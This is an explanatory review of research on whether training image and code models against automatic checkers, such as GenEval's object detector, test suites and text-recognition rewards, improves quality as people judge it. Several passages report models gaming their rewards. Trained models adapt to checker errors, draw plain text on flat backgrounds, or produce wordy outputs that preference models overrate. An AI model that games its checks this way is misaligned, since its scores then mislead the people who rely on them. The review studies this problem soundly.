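# Whether gains on automatically checked skills improve the overall quality that people judge

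## Checkable skills, overall quality and how to compare gains in the two

Developers train and rank many AI systems on skills that a program can check, such as whether an image contains the requested number of objects, whether a software patch passes its tests, or whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the answer key. Users want more than this from an image, a patch or a proof, so the same piece of work can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

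*Research Update* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes one task given to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had to add a function to stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library, that slices a string by visible characters, so that a family emoji built from several joined codes counts as one. The function passed all 26 tests that a human developer had written for the same task, and METR's reviewers found it functionally identical to the developer's version. They still judged the patch unfit to merge. It lacked adequate tests of its own and proper documentation, had formatting problems, and was wordier than the human version, partly because it did not use an existing helper function. METR estimated that the repairs would take about 15 minutes. These reviewers were METR's own staff, but maintainers of three other projects, who decide what enters the code,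 also refused many of the test-passing patches that METR (2026) showed them.

A *checkable skill*, such as passing tests, is an ability for which a program or narrow model can automatically decide whether a given output succeeds. That program or model is the *checker*. For code it is a test suite, for images it may be an object detector, and for maths an answer matcher. The *overall judgement* is a person's verdict on how well the whole output serves its purpose, such as agreeing to merge a patch or preferring one image to another. *Transfer* is the change in overall judgement that accompanies a given gain on a checkable skill. If a model's pass rate on tests rises by 20 percentage points and the share of its patches that maintainers accept rises by 10 points, the transfer for that gain is 10 points.

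An automatic checker can measure its own skill incorrectly. Test suites err in both directions. OpenAI, writing about flaws in coding benchmarks, noted that tests taken from pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, so a patch that solves the problem another way may fail. Tests can also leave behaviour uncovered. On another stdlib-js task, METR's agent wrote a loop function that returns its input array, while the human version returns nothing. The tests do not cover this difference, and the instructions do not specify which is right.

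Whether an automatic check measures a skill accurately depends on how the skill is defined. An answer matcher can correctly mark a final answer as right even when the model didn't solve the problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that a trained model rarely got right. For 2 of 25 such problems, they found no sound reasoning behind any of the correct answers.

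To test whether the skill tracks overall quality across models, researchers can compare many models' checker scores with people's judgments. A close match is useful to anyone choosing a model. But it is weak evidence that training the skill improves overall quality, because larger models trained on more data tend to improve at most things at once, and two abilities can rise together without either causing the other.

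Testing whether training on the skill changes overall quality requires a different experiment, in which researchers train a single model against the checker and people judge its outputs before and after. Even if scores on the skill track quality well across models, training on it may fail to improve quality, because a model trained directly to raise its score can learn ways of raising it that none of the compared models used.

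### How training on a checker works

A *verifiable reward* is a training signal that comes from a checker instead of human ratings. In the simplest version, which Yue and colleagues use, the reward is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Some checkers give partial credit. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image model with a counting reward equal to 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three objects earns 0.75 if the prompt asked for four.

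A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average of a group instead. For each prompt the model produces a group of outputs (64 per question in DeepSeekMath), and the checker scores each one. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every output:

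advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, but the objective gains nothing from shifting the probabilities beyond a set limit in a single update. DeepSeekMath used a trained model to score the outputs. With a verifiable reward, the checker scores them instead.

Suppose 2 patches in a group of 8 pass their tests. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing patch gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing patch about −0.58. If 6 of the 8 pass, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73, so a passing patch is reinforced more when passes are rare. If all 8 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues,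 2026) cites these all-failed groups as a reason the standard method gets stuck on the hardest problems.

The qualities that the checker leaves out do not affect this calculation. Two passing patches get the same advantage even if one has good documentation and the other has none. When the reward covers only the final outcome, GRPO also applies that one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. The redundant type checks in a passing patch therefore get the same advantage as the lines that made it pass. Readability may improve, decline or stay the same under such training, and the checker's score does not show which.

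A *KL penalty* is the usual guard against unwanted drift. It is a term that charges the model for moving away from its starting version, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the current model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence; DeepSeekMath used 0.04. If the starting model already draws decent pictures, staying near it tends to preserve whatever makes them decent, including qualities no checker measures. When Liu and colleagues left the penalty out while training their image model on a score for human preference, the pictures kept their quality but became far less varied.

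The penalty applies to harmful and useful drift alike. *AgentMath* (2025), a training recipe for maths models that use tools, omits it to make exploration easier. If only one of two experiments with the same checker penalises drift, people can therefore judge the resulting models differently.

Developers often report the results as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples passes the checker. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. To estimate the figure for one problem, they drew n samples, counted the c that passed, and computed

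pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all failures. With 10 samples of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

Whether training appears to help can depend on the choice of k. Yue and colleagues found that models trained on verifiable rewards beat their base models at pass@1 but fell behind them when k was large. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. They interpreted this as training making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while some rarer solutions dropped out. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern with standard training, which left average pass@256 half a point below the base models. But they gained 9.8 points over the base models by first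 showing the model a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its reach, so losing rarer solutions does not seem to be an unavoidable result of training on a checker. For a person who asks once and reads one answer, pass@1 is the figure that matters, since a high pass@100 helps only if something can pick out the sample that passes.

### How people's verdicts enter

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a *preference model*, which is a model trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual construction. The model gives each output a score r, and the probability that people prefer output 1 to output 2 is

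1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons since the 1950s. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an output that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a high score alone does not show that anyone would accept the output.

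A preference model stands in for human judges. According to the same survey, training against one can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically overdone outputs that score well but that people judge poorly. A preference score that holds steady while a model trains on some other reward is better evidence, because that training doesn't directly reward exploiting the score's flaws, though it is still weaker evidence than human judgments.

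*Elo ratings* are based on actual votes. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had collected more than 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

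The Bradley–Terry equation again turns the votes into ratings, this time with one score per model. On the conventional Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of decided votes. Elo's method updates the ratings after each game, but LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, fitted all the votes at once and had already stopped calling the result an Elo score. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, justify the change on the grounds that the batch fit converges on the models' true strengths, where such strengths exist, and the running update does not. Under either method a rating is relative to the other models, so a model can improve and still drop in rank if its rivals improve more.

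### Accounting for a gain

Where people accept or refuse outputs one at a time, a short formula connects the checker's score with their verdicts. Let p be the share of outputs that pass the checker, and a the share of those passing outputs that people accept. If people accept none of the outputs that fail, the share they accept overall is

A = p·a

and when p and a both move, the change in acceptance is

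ΔA = a(new)·Δp + p(old)·Δa

If a model's pass rate p rises from 40% to 60% and people keep accepting half of what passes (a = 50%), the overall acceptance rate A rises from 20% to 30%, so a 20-point gain in p produces a 10-point gain in A. If a instead falls to 40%, A rises only to 24%, because the higher pass rate adds 8 points (0.4 × 20) and the lower acceptance rate removes 4 (0.4 × 10). A would stay at 20% if a fell to one third. If a fell further, people would accept less of the model's work even though it passed more tests.

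The value of a can fall even if training makes nothing worse. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. Before training, it passes 40, and people accept 20 of those patches, or 50%. After training, it passes the same 40, with the same 20 accepted, plus 20 harder tasks, where people accept 4 patches. The acceptance rate is now 24 out of 60, or 40%. Sloppier work across all tasks could also lower the rate to 40%. Comparing people's verdicts on the same tasks before and after training can distinguish these two cases, which the formula alone cannot do.

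The assumption that people reject every output that fails is more plausible for code than for pictures. METR relied on it in its study with maintainers, after finding in a small check that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on 1 of 27 issues. With pictures, people may well like one best even if it shows three cats instead of the requested four. The formula then needs another term, (1 − p)·b, where b is the share of failing outputs that people accept anyway.

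The larger difficulty is that human judgement is noisy. When METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only about 68%.

A 50% acceptance rate looks different against that baseline than against 100%. Reviewers also vary. Liu, Shi and Sun note that people who compare outputs differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, among other things.

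Surface features, such as an answer's length and formatting, can also sway judgments. LMSYS added such features to the regression behind its ratings to estimate a model's strength with presentation held constant. Judges' standards may change over time too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* looks for rising standards in votes on fixed versions of models, because a drop in approval for a fixed version cannot come from a change in the model.

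When a reviewer rejects an output that passed the tests, the tests may have missed a bug, or the reviewer may have judged poorly that day or disliked the style. Both results may also be right about different things, as with the string-slicing function that worked but still needed another quarter of an hour of work. The rejection alone therefore doesn't show that the checker was wrong. Finding the cause requires the reviewer's stated reasons and, ideally, a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided.

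## Training an image model on its GenEval score

GenEval is a benchmark that tests whether an image model draws what its prompt describes. Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt published it in 2023, and developers have since used it both to compare models and as a reward in training. Its checks are narrow and explicit and leave out many qualities of a picture, so it is convenient for studying how training on an automatic check affects the qualities that the check doesn't measure.

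### How GenEval scores an image

GenEval has 553 short prompts, made by filling a few templates with everyday objects. A prompt may ask for one object, two objects ("a carrot and a couch"), a number of objects ("four giraffes"), a colour ("a purple bear") or a position ("a bench left of a bear"). The sixth type of prompt tests attribute binding, where the model must give each of two objects the right colour, as in "a brown giraffe and a white stop sign".

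A model called an object detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises in the finished picture. The program then counts the boxes, checks the colours of the objects, and uses the boxes' positions to work out which object is left of, right of, above or below the other. A picture passes if it meets every clause of its prompt. The GenEval score is the average of the six pass rates.

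Except on counting prompts, the official rule accepts extra objects, so a picture with two benches passes when the prompt asked for one. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, scored the same pictures under this rule and a stricter one that requires exact numbers. Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got 0.64 under the official rule and 0.51 under the strict one. Neither rule checks lighting, composition, style or whether an animal has the right number of legs.

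### The Flow-GRPO training run

Liu and colleagues used these checks as the reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in a series of steps, with a network predicting the direction of each step. Normally the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. GRPO needs varied outputs whose probabilities it can calculate, so Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same:

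next state = current state + corrected step + σ√Δt × ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, Δt is the length of the step, and σ is the noise level. The network controls the centre of each step but not how widely the noise spreads around it. Training used 24 pictures per prompt and only 10 steps per picture, against 40 in testing, because rough pictures are good enough to tell better from worse and the shorter process made training more than four times as fast.

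For counting prompts, a picture earned credit in proportion to how close its count was to the number requested. For colour and position prompts, it earned part of the reward for showing the right objects and the rest for the right colour or arrangement. According to Zhang and Liu, the code that Liu and colleagues released gives 0.75 to a picture of a bench and a bear in the wrong arrangement, and 1/3 to a picture missing either the bench or the bear.

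The training prompts came from GenEval's templates. Liu and colleagues removed every test prompt, including versions with the two objects swapped, and weighted the rest towards the model's weak skills. The ratio was 7 for position, 5 for counting, 3 for attribute binding, 1 each for colours and two objects, and 0 for single objects.

The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's image generator, scored 0.84. The position score improved most, from 0.24 to 0.99. Counting rose from 0.50 to 0.95, and attribute binding from 0.52 to 0.86.

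Some of the improvement carried over to things the model had not practised. In a separate run that trained on 60 kinds of object, the score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects improved from 0.13 to 0.48 at drawing five or six, although it still failed more than half the time. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, six of seven scores rose. The score for left-right and up-down relations nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while the texture score fell from 0.734 to 0.724.

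The wording of the prompts mattered more. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase the GenEval prompts while keeping their meaning. The score of a model trained with Flow-GRPO fell from 0.92 to 0.81, while the score of a Stable Diffusion 3 model without this training rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The researchers concluded that training had taught the model surface features of the prompts instead of the visual concepts. That seems too strong an explanation for the whole gain, since the trained model still led by 0.18 on the rephrased prompts. But it had led by 0.34 on the original prompts, so about half of its lead depended on phrasing that real users have no reason to follow.

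### What happened to the rest of the picture

To see whether the pictures got worse in other ways, Liu and colleagues generated images for DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, and scored them with several models rather than human judges. The aesthetic score comes from a simple model that predicts how attractive an image is. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates distortions and damaged textures, and ImageReward is a preference model that scores both how the picture looks and how well it matches the prompt.

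| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The two trained models have the same GenEval score but differ on the three quality measures. Training without the penalty lowered all three, and DeQA fell by almost a third. Training with the penalty lowered DeQA and the aesthetic score slightly and raised ImageReward.

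For this kind of model the penalty has a simple form. At each step it equals

KL = c × ‖v(current) − v(starting)‖²

where v(current) and v(starting) are the directions that the trained network and the original one predict for the same noisy image, and c depends only on the step and the noise level. The penalty therefore also covers changes that the detector cannot register, at the price of slower training. Liu and colleagues also compared the learning curves and found that the penalty does more than stopping early would, because the penalised model eventually reaches the same high reward with its quality scores intact.

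ImageReward looks like a measure of overall quality, but part of its rise may simply reflect the trained skill, because it also rewards matching the prompt. The two measures of appearance alone both fell slightly. On these numbers, the penalised model follows prompts better, and its pictures look about as good as before or very slightly worse.

Leaving out the penalty doesn't always do so much damage. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained FUDOKI, a model that builds images from discrete tokens, without a penalty. Its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.93, five other model-based scores improved, and the aesthetic score dipped slightly. Training with a penalty also reached 0.93 and raised most of the other scores further.

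### Which skills were new

An average GenEval score of 0.95 could mean that the model learned to draw things it could not draw before, or that it became more reliable at things it could already draw some of the time. If it only became more reliable, its new pictures should resemble ones the original model already produced, and there is less reason to expect their overall quality to change in ways GenEval doesn't check.

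To separate the two, Zhang and Liu drew 32 pictures for each of the 553 prompts from both the base model and the version Liu and colleagues had trained with the penalty. Both models started from the same random noise. Zhang and Liu then computed pass@k for each skill under their strict rule and asked how many pictures the base model needs for its chance of at least one success to match the trained model's chance with a single picture.

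| Skill | Success in one picture, before and after | Success in at least one of 32, before and after | Base pictures needed to match one trained picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55, 0.94 | 0.99, 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71, 0.89 | 0.96, 0.97 | 5 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.98 | 8 |
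| Position | 0.16, 0.94 | 0.69, 1.00 | more than 128 |

Zhang and Liu call the first four skills *sharpened*. The base model could already produce a correct picture within 32 attempts for 347 of the 353 prompts in these groups, and training mostly made it succeed on the first attempt. The model therefore had almost nothing new to learn on these skills, so the result is little evidence of what training could do on harder ones.

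Position is different, and Zhang and Liu call it *unlocked*. On 31 of the 100 position prompts, the base model failed in all 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeds 93% of the time. To check whether training had only made rare successes common, they generated 128 pictures with the base model for every position prompt. The chance of at least one success among the 128 averaged 0.89, below the trained model's 0.94 with a single picture.

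The base model struggled mainly with layout. On the 31 hardest prompts, it drew both objects in 28% of its pictures but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. The trained model arranged them correctly 98% of the time. In attribute binding, most of the improvement is sharpening, but the trained model at least occasionally solves nine of the ten prompts that the base model never solved.

Across the whole benchmark, one picture from the trained model is equivalent to 31 from the base model. No single skill has a value close to 31, which is a good reason to distrust the average.

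GRPO compares pictures within a group, so it can only reinforce differences that the group contains. If a base model succeeds on 1% of attempts at a prompt, a group of 24 will contain no successes about 79% of the time (0.99 to the power of 24). The noise level is fixed, so the model can't search more widely. By this reasoning, a prompt without successes should stay unsolved.

But all prompts share one network. If the base model fails at "a cup left of an umbrella" and a thousand similar prompts because it gives little weight to the word "left", then successes on some of those prompts adjust the network in a way that helps the others. Position prompts made up 41% of the training samples, and the base model got 16% of their pictures right, so there were plenty of successes to learn from. Zhang and Liu tested only the predictions of this explanation. They didn't measure whether updates from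 different prompts change the network in the same direction.

They also ran smaller training runs to see which improvements come first. After 14,000 pictures in a run on all skills, nearly all of the improvement was on prompts that the base model could already solve. In a run on position prompts alone, the model began to solve previously unsolved prompts after roughly 44,000 pictures, mostly those where both objects had appeared in training. By 78,000 pictures, its success rate on previously unsolved prompts was 45% where both objects had appeared in training and 13% where at least one had not. This was a single run, and the gap may close with more training, but the results suggest that an early rise in the reward is poor evidence that a model is acquiring a new ability.

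Zhang and Liu point to a similar disagreement in work on language models. Yue and colleagues found that training mainly made the base model more reliable at what it could already do, while *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and others, reported that longer training added new abilities. Zhang and Liu found both patterns in one model after one run, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from averaging over skills that respond differently to training.

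#### The purple bear

The penalised model made no progress on three colour prompts. One of them is "a purple bear", for which the base model draws a purple teddy bear every time. The detector has a separate category for teddy bears, so it finds no bear and all 32 pictures fail. When Zhang and Liu set the program to look for a teddy bear instead, every picture passed.

The KL penalty preserved this reading. A model that Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty draws a purple animal and passes 32 times out of 32, but all its pictures have the same pale background and nearly identical compositions, even from different starting noise. It also got worse at things that the checker does measure. The base model drew "a white sandwich" correctly in 9 of 32 pictures, the penalised model in 27, and the unpenalised model in only 1.

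A person who asked for a purple bear might be happy with either the toy or the animal. The toy's score of zero is therefore partly the checker's mistake, and the unpenalised model got its perfect score partly by adapting to that mistake. The two models differ by 32 passes on this prompt, but that difference is very weak evidence of which picture people would want.

#### Choosing among eight pictures

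If the base model produces correct pictures some of the time, a developer could skip training, generate several pictures per prompt and use the detector to choose one. Zhang and Liu estimated how much of the gain from training this would recover. For each prompt, they took the base model's chance of at least one success in k attempts and capped it at the trained model's success rate, so that the estimate would not count any improvement beyond what training achieved.

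Selecting from eight attempts recovers 90% of the gain on the five skills other than position, but only 41% of the gain on position. Over the whole benchmark, it recovers 73%. So an unchanged model can achieve most of what training achieved outside position, and keep its style and variety, by generating eight pictures for each one kept. But selection uses the same detector as training, so it will also discard good pictures that the detector wrongly rejects, such as one of a purple teddy bear.

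#### Less variety

The penalised model kept its quality scores, but its pictures became more alike. Zhang and Liu generated eight pictures for each of 200 prompts and measured the average distance between them with DINOv2, a network that represents images by their visual content. The distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

Some loss of variety might just reflect fewer mistakes, since pictures can be wrong in many ways. To check this, they repeated the measurement with only correct pictures, and the distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty preserved diversity. They mostly compared models trained with and without the penalty, and a loss of about a third is easy to overlook next to a model whose pictures are nearly identical.

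The drop was largest for position prompts. For "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually draws a dog wearing a tie, which fails the test. The trained model follows the prompt and draws a dog and a tie side by side on a plain background, in much the same layout every time. But many people would still find the dog wearing the tie the better photograph, and a user who asks for four pictures to pick a favourite now has less to choose from. Votes on one picture at a time would not measure this loss of variety.

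All these results come from one base model and one training method. Zhang and Liu used the same detector for the reward and for measuring success, and they did not have people evaluate the images.

### Text rendering and a human vote

Liu and colleagues trained the same model separately to write text inside pictures, with prompts that asked for a sign bearing a given phrase. A text-recognition program read the sign, and the reward was

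r = max(1 − number of character edits / length of the phrase, 0)

where the edits are the changes needed to turn the recognised text into the requested text. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.92. This is easy to misread as 92% of signs being correct. On 200 of the test prompts, Zhang and Liu counted how often the program could read back the exact phrase, and found 19% before training and 64% after. A sign with one wrong letter earns most of the reward, but a person who wanted to print it would have to throw it away.

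Later methods scored higher but sometimes did worse on other measures. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DiffusionNFT, a faster training method, and AWM both reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but the model's ImageReward on DrawBench fell from 0.87 before this training to −0.81 with DiffusionNFT and −0.64 with AWM. (Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so the size of the drop matters more than the sign.) Zhu and colleagues describe uniform backgrounds and blurred areas around the text in DiffusionNFT's pictures. When they let the model trained with their own method drift too quickly from its starting point, it produced plain text on flat backgrounds, which can score well because the checking program only reads the text.

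Very high text accuracy does not have to ruin the picture. Zhu and colleagues also ran AWM with *guidance*, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence as the model generates an image. Text accuracy was 0.96 and ImageReward was 0.96, which was slightly better than before training, though they thought the pictures looked oversaturated. Their own method scored 0.92 and 0.87. The two AWM models differ by only 0.01 in text accuracy but by 1.6 in ImageReward.

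Most of this evidence comes from preference models and other automatic scores, and little comes directly from people. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and Liu, who examined the rise in GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 most closely, asked people to compare pictures from before and after the training.

*GDRO* (2026) does report a human vote, on text rendering. People picked winners among pictures from FLUX.1, another image model, and two trained versions of it, one trained with Flow-GRPO and the other with GDRO, the paper's new method. Both trained versions had a text accuracy of 0.87. On quality, the untrained model won 33.1% of the comparisons, the GDRO version 33.8% and the Flow-GRPO version only 17.9%. The Flow-GRPO version also came last on how well the picture matched the prompt, with 16.9% against 26.7% for the untrained model. The three models' wins on text accuracy add up to only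 11%, so people apparently saw little difference in the text.

This is the clearest case of negative transfer in image training. The checked skill improved, but people liked the pictures less. The GDRO version had the same text accuracy without any loss, so the drop came from how the model reached that accuracy. The vote comes from a paper promoting a rival method, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

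The vote also helps show how far the automatic scores can be trusted. *GDRO* ran UnifiedReward, a preference model, on the same three models. It scored the Flow-GRPO version slightly higher than the untrained model on one of its three scales and slightly lower on the other two, with differences of less than 0.1 on values above 3. But people chose the Flow-GRPO version about half as often as the untrained model. A preference score may therefore barely change even when people readily notice a loss, so the nearly flat scores of Liu and colleagues' penalised model are less reassuring than they seem. UnifiedReward's scores did change more in more extreme cases. For example, all three were clearly lower for a Flow-GRPO version with a text accuracy of 0.95.

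### Adding preferences to the reward

One response is to reward overall quality as well, through a preference model. Adding rewards together is awkward because their scales differ and the developer has to choose weights. Wang and colleagues avoided this by tagging each training prompt with a single reward: the GenEval check, text accuracy, or PickScore (a preference model for images). The algorithm then compared each score only with others from the same reward.

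| Training of FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One model for all three rewards | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The combined model scored a few points lower on the checkable skills and only slightly lower on PickScore. At least at this level, the three goals conflict little enough that one model can do well on all of them. *GARDO* (2025) also adds reward models to the training. With GARDO, DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 on GenEval and 1.10 on ImageReward, while Zhu and colleagues list 0.92 and 0.63 for DiffusionNFT without it.

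These results are encouraging, but once PickScore is part of the reward, a high PickScore is no longer independent evidence of quality. Other preference models trained on similar human choices are likely to miss some of the same flaws. The more of these models a developer trains on, the more important it is to have people judge whether overall quality has improved.

### Training on preferences alone

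Training on people's choices between pictures might also improve the checkable skills without a checker, because people comparing two pictures made from the same prompt partly judge which one follows it better. Wan and colleagues found that training FUDOKI on PickScore alone also raised its GenEval score.

In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained directly on human choices, using about 850,000 pairs of pictures in which someone had preferred one to the other. The standard method, Diffusion-DPO, makes the preferred picture more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving every part of the picture equal weight. ToPO instead gives more weight to regions where the two pictures differ, especially those connected with words in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, the digits count for more than the background.

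This training raised the GenEval score of SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model, from 0.578 to 0.617. In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, people preferred the trained model's pictures overall in 66.0% of comparisons with the original model. The figure was 73.3% for visual appeal and 67.3% for faithfulness to the prompt.

ToPO gained 4 points on GenEval and won a clear majority of human votes. Liu and colleagues gained 32 points by training on GenEval, but their appearance scores stayed flat or fell slightly. People probably liked ToPO's pictures mostly for qualities that GenEval doesn't measure. Preference training also teaches layout slowly, since SDXL's score on position prompts only rose from 0.13 to 0.17.

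Preference training doesn't reliably help with composition either. MaPO, another preference method that Xu and colleagues tested on SDXL, raised ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.87 but lowered GenEval from 0.578 to 0.569. Diffusion-DPO raised the GenEval average slightly, but its position score fell. On an older model, ToPO raised GenEval from 0.488 to 0.509. When Xu and colleagues replaced ToPO's weights with uniform ones and changed nothing else, training lowered the score to 0.471 instead. With one run per setting, this result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that training on human choices improves a checkable skill when it connects those choices to the words of the prompt, and may otherwise improve the look of the picture while making the skill worse.

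## GenEval scores compared with human ratings

GenEval's detector can reject pictures many people would accept, as shown by the purple teddy bear that failed 32 times out of 32. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors matter in *GenEval 2* and found that the original GenEval now scores the best image models far too low. Their study concerns *composition*, meaning getting the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions into one picture. It doesn't settle whether people prefer the models that compose well, and the evidence on that is less clear.

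### Checking the detector against people

When GenEval appeared in 2023, its results matched human judgments on 83% of images, and on 91% of the images where all the annotators agreed. Kamath and colleagues made a new comparison using eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated one image for each of the 553 prompts, and six also generated a second set from longer, rewritten prompts like those in their training data. Three annotators judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority answer counted. The annotators answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Kamath and colleagues asked the second question only to keep complaints about quality out of the first answer.

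| Model, oldest first | Human score | GenEval score | Gap | Human score, rewritten prompts | GenEval score, rewritten prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | – | – | – |
| SDXL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
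| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

The gap between the GenEval score and the human rating is about 3 points or less for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google model also known as Nano Banana. GenEval underrates the new models, so they appear to have more room to improve on the test than they do. With rewritten prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev and from each of the last three models in the table, while the GenEval scores for these models were between 79.6 and 87.2.

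The errors also change how the models rank. On the original prompts, GenEval ranks Gemini third, 6 points behind Qwen-Image, but people rank it first by less than a point. Kamath and colleagues note that papers usually report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval.

The growing gap doesn't prove that the detector became less accurate. Suppose it always fails 17% of the good pictures and passes 17% of the bad ones. If people accept a share h of a model's pictures, the model's GenEval score is then

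score = 0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, h is 42.5% and the formula gives 45%, almost exactly the reported score, because the two kinds of error largely cancel out. For Gemini, h is 93.1%, so there are few bad pictures left to pass by mistake. The formula gives 78%, nearly 15 points below h, even though the detector's error rates are the same. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the 17% comes from the 2023 agreement figure and splitting it evenly between the two kinds of error is an assumption. But they suggest that better models account for much of what Kamath and colleagues call *benchmark drift*, the growing error of a fixed checker as the outputs it scores change.

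How a picture looks also affects its GenEval score. GenEval's detector learned its categories from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from 2014, in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a confidence of 0.91, but it labelled one by Bagel, a model from 2025, as a bench, so that picture failed. A detector trained on such photographs learns the usual angle and surroundings along with the object, and it becomes less reliable when image models start to draw the object differently. GenEval also had other faults from the beginning. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the boxes marking the two objects overlap too much, and the program often gets the colour wrong when an object has holes that show the background.

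The model that Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval scored 0.95. No model in the audit scored above 0.872, even where people accepted about 95% of the pictures, so correct pictures alone don't seem to be enough to reach 0.95. Some of the difference probably comes from drawing objects in the way the detector recognises best, such as a dog and a tie side by side on a plain background.

### Atoms and whole prompts

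Kamath and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2. They measure a prompt's difficulty in *atoms*. An atom is a single object, attribute, number or relation, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 of each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside COCO.

People checked pictures for half of these prompts, atom by atom. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the atoms right, but it got every atom right in only 35.8% of its pictures.

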